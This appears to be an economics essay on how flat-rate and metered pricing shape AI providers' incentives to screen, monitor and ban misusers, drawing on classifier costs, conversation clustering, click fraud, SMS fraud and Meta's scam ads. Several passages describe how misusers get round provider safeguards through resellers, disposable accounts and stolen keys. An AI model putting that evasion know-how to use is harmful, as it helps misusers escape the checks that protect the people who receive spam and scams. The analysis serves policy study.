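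| Customer | Cost of running the model | Screening at 23% | Screening at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | $50 | $11.50 | $0.40 |
| Subscriber using 4% of the plan | $80 | $18.40 | $0.64 |
| Subscriber using all of the plan | $2,000 | $460 | $16 |

Screening the heaviest subscriber with the old classifiers would have cost more than twice the subscription fee. The newer system cuts that to 8% of the fee, so screening such customers now costs little compared with running the model.

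Human review can cost more than that. At $10 per million tokens, the full plan covers 160,000 exchanges a month of 5,000 tokens each. A screen that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would produce 160 false alarms from one honest subscriber, and reviewing each one separately would cost $320. An API customer who spends $200 would produce four, which would cost $8 to review. A provider therefore has good reason to review heavy accounts as a whole and record the result. Anthropic uses what it calls account trust signals to reduce false alarms on its Opus models, though it still runs its classifiers on every request.

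Those classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. So an agent that works through a large set of documents adds far more to T than its user's short instructions alone would.

Metering gives the provider better payment records, because a large job on the API requires a large payment. The provider can see heavy use under either scheme, since it also has to count subscribers' tokens to enforce the cap. But a million personalised emails written with Fable would appear as $24,000 in charges on the API, compared with three ordinary $200 payments on fully used subscriptions. Investigators can compare a large bill with what they know about the customer's business.

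Customers who pay by the token have a reason to watch their bills, so some will report a stolen API key before the provider notices the theft. Billing records are less useful when the payment card is stolen, because they lead to the card's owner.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

A provider that screens single requests can score a conversation and then discard it. Finding one operation spread over many accounts costs more, because the provider has to keep records and compare them. Any single account in the 20,000-account resale network that Anthropic described might have looked normal.

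Comparing every conversation with every other is impractical, since 100 million conversations make about 5 quadrillion pairs. Anthropic's Clio system groups them instead. According to *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (Axios, 2024), Clio first records features of each conversation, such as its topic and the number of exchanges. It then puts similar conversations together, gives each group a title and summary, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can search. A group about writing misleading fundraising emails, for example, would get an analyst's attention. Clio anonymises and aggregates the data, which protects users' privacy better than if analysts read individual conversations.

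Even the first of these steps costs much more than a probe. Suppose a small model reads 5,000 tokens of each conversation and writes a 200-token description. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, this costs 0.06 cents per conversation, or $60,000 for 100 million. That is more than twice the combined $27,300 cost of the second screen and human review in the earlier example. It doesn't include storage, grouping or the analysts' time.

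The provider can reduce the cost by describing only a sample of conversations. A 1% sample would still include about 1,000 conversations from a spam campaign of 100,000, which is plenty to reveal a pattern.

### Why severe misuse requires screening everything

Sampling doesn't work for someone who needs only a few answers. If that person has 20 conversations and the provider checks 1% at random, the chance that it checks at least one is:

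1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Checking 11% would raise the chance to about 90%, but the provider might still review the conversation only after the model had given a dangerous answer. To block the answer, the provider has to screen each exchange as it happens.

The provider would not be able to tell from payments or volume of use which accounts to screen. Twenty long exchanges with Fable cost about what a student might spend on an essay, and they use only a small part of a subscription. T therefore has to include all traffic from light users as well as heavy ones.

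The possible harm also makes it reasonable to accept more false alarms. Suppose q is the chance that a flagged request is dangerous, H is the harm from answering it if it is, and h is the cost of wrongly blocking an honest user. Blocking does less damage than answering when q·H is greater than (1 − q)·h, which means:

q > h / (H + h)

If a wrong block costs $1 and a successful scam does $10 of damage, the provider should block any request with more than a 9% chance of being a scam. If answering a harmful request could contribute $1 million of expected harm, the provider should block any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. This helps explain why Anthropic was willing to block nearly all biology questions at first but would never treat ordinary emails that way.

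A cheap first screen makes it affordable to monitor all use. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also starts with a fast classifier that only determines whether a conversation is about biology, then runs a more expensive check on the conversations that are.

The few cases that reach an expert can still be hard to decide. In 2026, Anthropic cut off researchers who had concealed their location and the purpose of their biology work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company didn't know whether they intended to develop a dangerous pathogen, because the same research could have led to a vaccine.

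## Does flat-rate or metered pricing give providers more reason to police abuse?

A provider that has found an abusive account still has to decide whether to close it. Closing it saves money if the abuser pays a flat fee and costs more than that to serve, as some may, but abusers who pay by the token are usually profitable, so closing their accounts usually reduces the provider's profit.

### What closing an account is worth

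Suppose an abuser uses q units a month, and each unit costs the provider c to serve. The abuser pays either a flat fee F or a price p per unit. Closing the account changes the provider's monthly profit by:

flat fee: cq − F

metered: −(p − c)q

Keeping abusers can also lead to lawsuits, fines, new regulation and lost customers. Let H be what the provider expects to lose each month in these ways. It leaves out any harm to strangers that never comes back to the provider. A provider that cares only about profit closes the account when:

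flat fee: H > F − cq

metered: H > (p − c)q

A fully used $200 plan costs Anthropic an estimated $2,000 a month to serve, so closing the account saves $1,800 a month even if H is zero. Someone buying the same tokens on the API would pay $8,000. Closing that account would give up $6,000 a month after serving costs, so it is worthwhile only if H exceeds $6,000.

The $6,000 is a loss only if the abuser would have paid API prices. The scammer whose messages earned 1 cent each would not pay $8,000 for tokens that bring in $1,600, so metered pricing keeps that scammer out without a ban. The abusers who do pay API prices are those who earn more than the tokens cost, and a provider loses money by banning them.

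The sums also depend on what else the provider could do with its chips:

| Capacity | Cost of serving the abuser | Gain from closing the $200 plan | Gain from closing the API account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, so another API customer would buy the tokens | $8,000 in lost sales | $7,800 | zero |
| Normal | $2,000 | $1,800 | −$6,000 |
| Idle, with running costs a tenth of normal | $200 | zero | −$7,800 |

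During a shortage, a metered provider can ban abusers without losing revenue, because someone else will buy the tokens. Even a flat-rate provider has no financial reason to ban anyone when its chips are idle. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. Kahn warns that these commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows. A slowdown would also weaken Anthropic's financial reasons to ban people, because more of its chips would be idle.

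Under metered pricing, a provider also earns more the longer it takes to detect abuse. If it takes three months to catch the API account, it earns $18,000, whereas three months of the $200 plan used to its limit costs it $5,400.

Stolen bank cards are an exception. When the bank reverses the payments, the provider has spent $2,000 serving the account and earned nothing. Metering therefore gives a provider a strong reason to check that a customer can pay, but much less reason to check what a paying customer does with the tokens.

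### Honest heavy users and dangerous light ones

An engineer who uses the full $200 plan for legitimate work costs as much to serve as a spammer who uses all of it. Closing either account saves the provider $1,800, so a flat fee gives it a motive to remove heavy users whether or not they do any harm. Anthropic's weekly limits restricted both kinds of user.

A provider also needs less evidence of abuse to justify closing a heavy account under flat-rate pricing. Suppose it expects to lose $10,000 if the account turns out to be abusive. On the API, closing the account means giving up the $6,000 margin, which makes financial sense only if the provider is more than 60% sure of abuse. On the $200 plan, closing the account would save money even if the provider knew the user was honest. Flat-rate customers therefore have more reason to worry about careless bans, while the people whom abuse could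 harm are at greater risk from a metered provider that waits for certainty.

A provider can also deal with honest heavy users by lowering the cap, which loses less goodwill than banning them. If full use of the plan cost only $200 to serve, closing a fully used account would save nothing, and the provider's decision would depend entirely on H.

With a light user, by contrast, the provider loses more by closing the account under a flat fee than under metered pricing. Twenty long exchanges with Fable cost about $1.40 to serve, assuming a 75% margin on API prices. If someone planning an attack has these exchanges each month on a $200 plan, the provider loses $198.60 a month by closing the account, compared with $4.20 on the API. Both sums are well below the $1,000 expected loss if the exchanges add even a one-in-a-million chance of the provider losing $1 billion. The decision depends on H under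 either scheme, but a flat fee gives the provider no extra reason to look for this person.

Two of the earlier cases fit the flat-rate condition. A text message costs a phone company almost nothing to carry, so closing a spammer's $50 prepaid plan saved almost nothing and could lose the company $50 a month in revenue. That may be one reason detection was slow, though the spam numbers were also hard to spot. GitLab and Heroku gave computing away, so F was zero and every hour of cryptocurrency mining cost them money. Both later cut back their free offerings.

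### Can metered revenue pay for monitoring?

The main argument for metered pricing is that revenue grows with the traffic the provider has to screen. Suppose a provider spends 1% of its revenue on monitoring. An API customer who pays $8,000 for 800 million tokens contributes $80 to monitoring, or 10 cents per million tokens. A subscriber who uses the same number of tokens for $200 contributes $2, or a quarter of a cent per million.

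Light subscribers make up some of the difference. In the earlier example of 100 subscribers, five used the whole plan and 95 used 4% of it. Together they pay $20,000 for about 7 billion tokens, so a monitoring budget of 1% of revenue provides 2.8 cents per million tokens. If two of the light users start running agents up to the cap, traffic rises by more than a fifth but the budget stays the same. On the API, that extra traffic would add $154 to the budget.

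Metering makes monitoring easier to afford, but a profit-seeking provider will pay for it only as long as another dollar spent prevents more than a dollar of losses. Finding a heavy abuser on the $200 plan is worth $1,800 a month plus H, so the provider can justify a fairly expensive search. Finding the same abuser on the API is worth H minus $6,000, which may well be negative, so the provider has less reason to search.

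The funding argument is also weaker now that screening adds so little to computing costs. But human review is still expensive enough for the argument to matter, particularly at a small company with little cash.

### Who pays when providers compete?

If every provider has to monitor, competition passes the cost on to customers, and the pricing scheme determines how they share it. In the earlier example of nine light users and one heavy user, if monitoring adds 10 cents to the cost of each unit, metering at cost charges a light user about 19 cents for monitoring and the heavy user $1.79. Under a flat fee, monitoring costs 40 cents for a light user and $2 for the heavy one, but each pays 56 cents if everyone stays. Light users therefore pay more than it costs to monitor them, which gives them another reason to leave.

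If one provider is stricter than its rivals, however, a heavy abuser banned from its flat-rate plan may move to a competitor and cost that company $1,800 a month. The competitor then has a reason to become stricter too. A banned API customer, by contrast, takes $6,000 of monthly profit to whichever rival will accept them, so competition among metered providers rewards those that screen customers less.

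Monitoring can also drive away honest customers. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data-retention terms among several likely reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. He doesn't estimate how much each contributed. A large business may care more about having its conversations stored for 30 days than about the price of the screening.

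### Paid by the click

Search engines charge advertisers for each click on an ad, and they have had to police abuse under this metered pricing for decades. Websites that display the ads get a share of the money, so a site's owner can earn more by clicking on the ads or having software do it. An advertiser may also click on a competitor's ads to use up the competitor's budget. One industry group estimated that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines in the third quarter of 2007 may have been fraudulent.

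A search engine that charges per click gets paid for every fake click it fails to detect. In 2006, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, was quoted as calling it "a perfect economic solution" to let click fraud happen, because advertisers would notice the bad clicks and lower their bids. *Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) examines this idea with a model in which two advertisers bid for one slot. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bidder's price for each click. It can also set a budget, and it leaves the auction when the budget runs out.

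Suppose 1,000 real customers will click, and the losing advertiser values those clicks at $800 in total. It bids 80 cents a click, and the winner pays that price, so the search engine earns $800. If both advertisers know there will also be 250 fake clicks, the loser bids 64 cents, and the winner pays that for 1,250 clicks, which is still $800. Schmidt's argument holds here because the fraud changes neither the advertisers' profits nor the search engine's revenue.

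In practice, advertisers don't know how much fraud to expect. Suppose there are usually no fake clicks, but one time in four there are 1,000 of them. Working through Wilbur and Zhu's equations with these invented numbers gives two different results:

- If both advertisers value the real clicks at $800, each sets a budget of 1,000 clicks to avoid paying for a flood of fakes. Bids fall to 60 cents, and the search engine earns $600.
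- If one advertiser values the clicks at $2,000, it would rather pay for the fakes than risk losing the slot. Its rival, which could still protect itself with a budget, bids 70 cents. The winner pays that for 1,250 clicks on average, so the search engine earns $875.

A search engine therefore has a strong reason to stop fraud where advertisers compete closely, but may profit from some fraud where one advertiser is far ahead. Wilbur and Zhu suggest a neutral auditor, because a search engine that explained its detection methods to advertisers would also teach fraudsters how to avoid them.

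*An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks* (Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya, 2008) is more optimistic. In its model, better filtering benefits the search engine as well as advertisers and honest websites, so the search engine has an incentive to invest in it. Both papers analyze incentives and don't measure what search engines did. Google did pay $90 million in 2006 to settle a click-fraud lawsuit, and search engines normally refunded advertisers who could show evidence of fake clicks.

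Those refunds depended on the victim receiving the bill, as the owner of a stolen API key does. But when a spammer buys tokens, the victims are the people who receive the spam. They aren't billed, and the spammer won't dispute the charges.

### Text messages sent to nobody

Many apps text a one-time password to people who sign up. A fraudster can use bots to request these passwords repeatedly for phone numbers that earn the fraudster a share of the delivery fee. The app's owner pays for every message, while the phone company that delivers it and the intermediaries earn money from it. The industry calls this artificially inflated traffic.

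Elon Musk said in December 2022 that fraudulent phone traffic was costing Twitter $60 million a year outside North America, Commsrisk reports. He accused some phone companies of taking part in the fraud and ordered Twitter to cut off any whose traffic was more than 10% fraudulent. He said this caused "some havoc in many parts of the world".

In its paper *AIT*, Ericsson, which sells equipment to phone networks, defends phone companies against accusations of "willful blindness". It argues that a phone company may not know where messages come from, because there are often three or four intermediaries between the company and an app's owner. It also argues that the extra revenue is insignificant for a phone company and that fraud drives customers to services such as WhatsApp, from which phone companies earn nothing.

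Ericsson puts more of the blame on contracts. A phone company often gives one intermediary the exclusive right to deliver messages to its network, usually choosing the one that promises the largest minimum payment. The intermediary may then raise prices as much as tenfold to meet its promise. For example, an intermediary that promised $1 million a year might plan to sell 20 million messages at 5 cents each. If the high price drives away customers and it sells only 12 million, it is $400,000 short, and eight million fake messages would make up the difference. A reseller of AI access that had promised to buy a minimum number of tokens would have the same reason to accept any traffic it could find.

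The fraud eventually hurt the business. Big brands now describe text messaging as "a damaged channel", according to TechCentral. But the damage falls on honest phone companies as well as careless ones. A company that tolerates fake messages keeps the revenue from them and bears only part of the loss of trust, so concern for its reputation gives it less reason to stop them than if it bore the whole loss.

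### When the provider counts the tokens

Per-token billing also gives the AI provider a reason to overstate token counts. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so a provider can report more tokens than its model produced and charge more for the same answer. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that this raises the provider's profit and that the customer can't prove it happened.

They considered whether requiring the provider to reveal how likely the model was to produce each token would solve the problem, since a customer could then challenge an implausible split. Under that requirement, finding the longest plausible split is too hard to do efficiently. But the team wrote a simpler program that found splits long enough to overcharge users significantly without looking suspicious, and it cost less to run than it brought in. They tested it on open models and don't accuse any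 company of doing this.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. At $40 per million output tokens, "Damascus" costs 0.008 cents as two tokens and 0.016 cents as four. If a token averages four characters, the equivalent price is $10 per million characters, and the word costs 0.008 cents however the provider splits it. They prove that if the price of an output is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only charging in proportion to characters removes the incentive to misreport. The provider's profit would then vary from token to token, but the provider could set the price to keep the same average margin.

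Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from overcounting hidden reasoning, because customers can't count characters they can't see. A flat fee doesn't completely remove the temptation to overcount either. If a provider overcounts a subscriber's tokens, the subscriber reaches the cap sooner and costs less to serve.

### Scam advertisements at Meta

Meta's sale of ads on Facebook and Instagram is the closest large-scale comparison to selling tokens to misusers. Advertisers bid in auctions and pay more as their ads reach more people, so a scammer who advertises heavily is a valuable customer. The people who lose money to the scam are not part of the sale. Showing another ad costs Meta very little, so almost all of the price is margin, whereas an AI company has to pay for computing each token.

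In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents that describe how Meta weighed revenue from ads for scams and banned goods against the risks (republished in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024, Meta projected that these ads would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. According to one document, scam ads with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In another, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion.

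In the removal condition, (p − c)q was close to $7 billion a year for these ads, while the legal part of H was a payment of at most $1 billion, which less than two months' revenue from the ads would cover. The November 2024 document concluded that the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. It also said Meta's leadership had decided to act only when regulators were about to act.

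Several of Meta's rules limited how much revenue enforcement could cost:

- Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud.
- Some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts, while a small advertiser might lose its account after eight reports of financial fraud.
- In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't supposed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. The limit included honest ads that the team blocked by mistake.

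A profit-seeking company that weighs an advertiser's margin against H, the loss it expects from a real scammer, would choose a 95% threshold only if the margin were almost as large as H. Meta may also have wanted to avoid banning honest businesses, which is a better reason for caution.

Meta charged advertisers more to win ad auctions when it suspected them of fraud but wasn't certain enough to ban them. This reduced the number of scam ads, and the higher prices made up for some of the lost revenue. Meta said its tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

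Meta disputes much of this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads, but gave no corrected figure. He said the company had made the estimate to justify spending on enforcement, that it had no policy of acting only when forced, and that the 0.15% figure wasn't a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta told Which? (2025), a British consumer organisation, that they had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months. The drop could mean there were fewer scams, but it could also mean people were discouraged from reporting them, since the documents show that in 2023 Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages.

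Meta's business in China provides better evidence that revenue affected enforcement. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion on Meta's ads in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Staff later found that specially protected accounts were paying for most of a sample of banned ads. One of them asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the China team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to do more against scams everywhere.

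Metered pricing alone doesn't explain how much fraud Meta accepted. Google also charges for advertising by use, yet an internal Meta review found that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google's. Meta's consultants reported that Google required thorough identity checks in China and that TikTok was also stricter than Meta.

### What AI companies have earned and given up

Anthropic estimates that customers who break its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which reports on the company's stock market filing. Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so these customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If all of that came from API sales at a 75% margin, the gross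 profit would be $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion.

Not all of these customers did harm. The estimate covers breaches of either usage policies or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). A programmer in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve may be breaking its terms just by signing up. The estimate also leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch. For both reasons, it isn't comparable with Meta's 10%.

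Anthropic recorded this revenue before it restricted the accounts. The estimate therefore shows that a metered provider can earn large sums while it is still looking for abuse, but it doesn't measure how much revenue Anthropic lost by restricting them. Anthropic warned investors that it had expanded enforcement in August and September, which could reduce revenue and growth, and that some customers might return through new accounts.

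Anthropic was expanding enforcement even though this reduced sales. The simple metered condition would not predict that if H were small. But Anthropic was short of computing capacity at the time and could probably resell some of what enforcement freed. It was also about to publish its accounts, when undetected abuse would have been more embarrassing. We can't tell from the filing whether Anthropic acted for these reasons or because it was willing to lose money for safety.

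The clearest case of an AI company turning away paying customers is Anthropic's 2025 ban on majority-Chinese-owned companies. An executive put the cost in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) that the company had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He was defending Anthropic's record to the US government, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice, and neither figure comes with a calculation.

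Anthropic's reasons for the ban are partly commercial. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites the risks that Chinese law could force these firms to share data or help intelligence services, and that the firms could use distillation to build competing models. A customer who uses $1 million of tokens to train a rival model could cost Anthropic far more than that in future sales. For distillation, H therefore includes a direct commercial loss, so a metered provider may want to stop it even if no law requires this, whereas it has no comparable commercial reason to stop a spammer.

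### When law and reputation outweigh the margin

One objection to these comparisons is that no sensible company would risk its whole business for the $6,000 a month it makes from an abusive API account. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averages about $183 million a day, or $137 million after direct costs at a 75% margin. Closing the account would be more profitable if keeping it added more than a 1 in 23,000 chance each month of losing a day's sales.

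Governments can impose losses on that scale. After US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic's filing warns that future rules could require controls against abuse or stop the company from serving customers linked to China. A company that expects such rules may tighten its enforcement early, hoping to avoid stricter ones.

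Some companies have duties besides making a profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. This allows its directors to close an account even when (p − c)q is larger than H, but doesn't specify how much profit they should give up.

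The objection is strongest for severe misuse. If investigators traced a biological attack to a particular model, the provider could face lawsuits, new laws and a loss of customers, and the damage would far exceed anything it earned from the attacker. This is true whether the attacker was a flat-rate subscriber or an API customer, so the pricing scheme hardly affects the provider's reason to police such misuse.

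It is much weaker for ordinary spam and fraud. Someone who receives a scam email usually can't tell which model wrote it, and no single message is likely to cause a scandal. Meta's documents suggest that a company's revenue from this kind of harm can exceed what it expects to lose from fines and bad publicity. For an AI provider, H may be only a few dollars a month for each spammer, which is far too little to outweigh $6,000 of margin on the API. On a $200 plan, H is irrelevant because the provider already loses $1,800.

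## Which mixed pricing and access rules suit which kinds of misuse?

Most providers combine flat and metered pricing, and add rules about who can buy how much. Rules that make accounts more expensive to open, or limit how quickly their usage can grow, suit spam and other high-volume misuse, while spending limits suit the misuse of stolen API keys. Only checks on the request and the person do much to stop someone who wants help with a single dangerous task.

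### An allowance with metered use beyond it

With Anthropic's usage credits, a spammer gets the plan's full discount up to the cap and pays API rates after that. A message that earns 1 cent then costs 5 cents to write, so the spammer has to stop or open another account. In June 2026, a second $200 plan provided use worth up to $8,000 at API prices, while $200 of credits buys $200 of use. Charging API rates above the cap therefore restrains only people who can't easily get another account. Anthropic makes getting one slightly harder by refusing a phone number that already belongs to another Claude account.

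Credits also weaken the protection a flat fee gives against theft, especially if the subscriber sets the monthly credit limit to "unlimited" and turns on automatic top-ups, as Anthropic allows.

### Prepaid credit and spending limits

A provider that bills at the end of the month may serve a customer for weeks before finding out that they can't pay. Most of Anthropic's API customers therefore buy credit in advance and lose access when it runs out, as Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* explains. Google made prepayment the default for new users of its Gemini API in 2026. Google's *Billing* gives a minimum purchase of $10 and a maximum of $5,000. Customers with a consistent payment history can later switch to paying after use, according to Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend*.

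Prepayment leaves the price of a token unchanged, so spam and distillation are as profitable as before. It does limit how much a thief can use with a stolen key. If the key's owner has $50 of credit and no automatic top-ups, the thief can use about $50. The provider can still lose money when someone buys credit with a stolen bank card.

A hard spending limit protects customers in much the same way. OpenAI offers one for a whole organisation, for a project or, according to its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, for a single key. A budget alert gives much less protection. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a victim's post on Google's developer forum, describes an alert that went off while the charges continued.

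Even a firm limit can let some spending through, because billing data can arrive late. Google warns that its data can run about ten minutes behind. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a family tyre shop in Brazil reports $7,500 in charges within one hour in June 2026. The shop's cloud bill was normally $44 a month. At that rate of spending, a ten-minute delay would add $1,250 in charges beyond the limit.

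### Limits that rise with payment history

API providers sort customers into tiers and let established customers buy more. The table combines information from OpenAI's *Rate limits*, Google's billing guide and Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

| Provider | What the customer needs | Most use per month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 of credit bought | $500 |
| OpenAI | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 |
| OpenAI | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 |
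| Google | A billing account | $250 |
| Google | $100 paid, 3 days since first payment | $2,000 |
| Google | $1,000 paid, 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |
| Anthropic | Usage history and good standing | $500, $1,000 or $200,000, by tier |

Anthropic may start new customers on an even lower tier, which it describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

A waiting period is effective against misusers who rely on disposable accounts. A spammer who loses each account within a day or two would never complete Google's three-day wait. A purchase requirement is much weaker, because misusers can spend the credit they buy on misuse.

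Under OpenAI's earlier tiers, quoted in the forum thread *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a customer had to pay $1,000 and wait 30 days before using $10,000 a month. A customer can now buy $500 of credit and use up to $200,000 a month, and OpenAI lists no waiting period. Anthropic seemed to have dropped its waiting periods by December 2025, according to Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*, but its tiers now depend on customers' history again. Faster upgrades help both honest start-ups and misusers expand.

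A distiller needs far fewer accounts on a tier with a higher monthly cap. Using $1 million of tokens in a month takes 2,000 accounts capped at $500 each, but only five capped at $200,000. However, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's distillation case averaged perhaps $43 of use each, well below even Google's $250 cap, so these monthly limits would not constrain a misuser who already spreads work that thinly.

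A good payment history also makes an account more useful to a thief, because it can raise the account's spending cap. The tyre shop had used Google's cloud since 2020, so at $44 a month it had paid well over $1,000. Google counts spending on all its cloud products towards a customer's tier, so under the current rules the shop would qualify for the top tier and a cap of at least $20,000. Google could use this history to judge whether the owner would pay small bills, but not to identify who was using the key.

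Limits on tokens per minute don't help much once an account reaches a high tier. Anthropic's top standard tier allows 4 million uncached input tokens and 800,000 output tokens a minute on Fable 5.2. That usage costs $64 a minute at list price, so a thief with a stolen key could use up the $200,000 monthly cap in about 52 hours. Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's use can rise above its recent peak. This would slow a thief if the key was rarely used, but not if it belonged to a company that already runs large jobs.

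### Deposits and monitoring charges

Refundable deposits and separate monitoring charges have been proposed, but no major AI provider appears to use either. Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* rules out paying a deposit to reach a higher tier. Google offers prepaid credit, but customers who close their accounts usually lose whatever is left, so it isn't a refundable deposit.

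Suppose a provider takes a $200 deposit and returns it after six months without a serious breach. An honest customer loses about $5 in interest, at a rate of 5%. The spammer from the earlier example earns about $370 from the first week's allowance on a $200 plan, for a profit of about $170. If the provider closes the account at the end of that week and keeps the deposit, the spammer loses about $30 instead.

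If a provider can keep the deposits of users it bans, it has a financial reason to catch abusers, but also to ban honest users. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If each of those users had paid a $200 deposit, the company would have had to return $8.4 million. An independent body could hold the deposits and decide disputes, though that would add costs.

A monitoring charge would add the cost of screening and review to the price of each token. In the earlier example, a provider spent $325,000 a month to monitor 500 billion tokens, or 65 cents per million. That would raise a price of $10 per million tokens by 6.5%. A small model that costs 10 cents per million would become more than seven times as expensive for honest users, but spamming with it would still be profitable, because a 5,000-token message that earns 1 cent would cost under 0.4 cents to write.

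The provider would also have to spend the money on monitoring, which a separate line on the bill doesn't guarantee. If monitoring were optional, misusers would decline it, though it would suit businesses that want to watch their own staff or customers. OpenAI already advises developers who build on its models to limit how much each user can do and to consider reviewing heavy users by hand.

### Identity checks and verified access

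In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may get the request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Checking only some accounts saves money and spares most users the process, but someone misusing the model can respond to a request by abandoning that account and trying another.

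The verification that removes the five-hour limit from Ultra plans is less intrusive. Anthropic does it automatically, using account and payment records among other things, as the Taiwanese journalist 林 reports in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (2026). Newer accounts can stay capped at first, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). The weekly allowance is the same either way, so verification affects only how quickly someone can use it. This matters if resellers lose their accounts within days, because a reseller whose account Anthropic closes after a day could have sold the whole weekly allowance without the five-hour limit, but only part of it with the limit.

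Verified access goes further by giving approved people answers that other users can't get. Anthropic offers it to security teams and life scientists who apply. Suppose 1 in 10,000 flagged biology requests is dangerous, and answering a dangerous one does $1 million of expected harm. The expected harm from answering a flagged request is then $100, so under the earlier blocking rule the provider should block it unless a wrong block would cost an honest user more than about $100. If vetting reduces the risk to 1 in 10 million, the expected harm falls to 10 cents, and the provider should answer a scientist who would otherwise lose an hour's work.

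These figures are invented, and outsiders can't easily tell how much vetting lowers the risk. Spammers don't need restricted capabilities, so verified access doesn't affect them.

### Four misusers compared

The table compares four misusers. Each of the spammer's messages takes 5,000 tokens and earns 1 cent. The distiller wants $1 million worth of tokens at $10 per million tokens. The thief has someone else's API key or login. The fourth misuser wants help with one dangerous task, which takes twenty long exchanges with Fable and costs $5.60. "E" marks an effect observed in a real case, sometimes one involving phones or free computing instead of AI. "R" marks an effect inferred from prices and terms.

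| Rule | Spammer | Distiller | Thief | One dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance, then API rates | Price rises up to 40-fold after the cap (R) | Same, so more plans are cheaper than credits (R) | Volume stops at the cap if credits are off (R) | No change (R) |
| Prepayment and spending limits | Price unchanged, but leaves a payment record (R) | Same (R) | Volume stops near the limit (E) | Payment record only (R) |
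| Limits that rise with history | Less volume per new account (R) | Work spread over many accounts (E) | More volume from older accounts (R) | No change (R) |
| Identity checks | Each account costs more and is easier to trace (E) | Buys through resellers, so harder to trace (E) | Provider traces the owner instead (R) | Traceable unless using a reseller or false identity (R) |
| Verified access | No change (R) | Little change (R) | Gets the owner's permissions (R) | Fewer dangerous answers (R) |
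| $200 deposit (proposal) | $200 more per closed account (R) | Up to $400,000 more for 2,000 accounts (R) | No change, since the owner has paid (R) | Loses $200 only if caught (R) |
| Monitoring charge (proposal) | 0.3 cents more per message (R) | $65,000 more (R) | Owner pays it (R) | 20 cents more (R) |

The evidence is indirect even for entries marked "E" in the table. GitLab's bank card requirement reduced mining for a while, which suggests that more expensive accounts discourage low-value misuse, but it didn't test passport checks. Distillers bought from resellers partly because Anthropic doesn't sell in China, not only to avoid identity checks. Spending caps clearly do stop use. Google paused one honest start-up's service at its $250 cap, and would have paused a thief's too.

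The rules also affect how much the provider gains from enforcement, though nobody has measured this:

- Usage credits turn a heavy subscriber from a loss into a source of profit once they pass the cap, which weakens the provider's reason to close the account.
- Prepayment removes the risk of an unpaid bill, so the provider has less reason to look closely at a new customer.
- Under history-based limits, an abuser who pays reliably can buy more and becomes more valuable to the provider.
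- Identity checks make a ban harder to evade without making it more profitable.
- Verified access probably increases the provider's losses if an approved user does serious harm, because the provider chose to trust that person.
- A deposit that the provider keeps would make bans more profitable.
- A monitoring charge would help pay for the search, but the provider would collect more of it by keeping heavy abusers.

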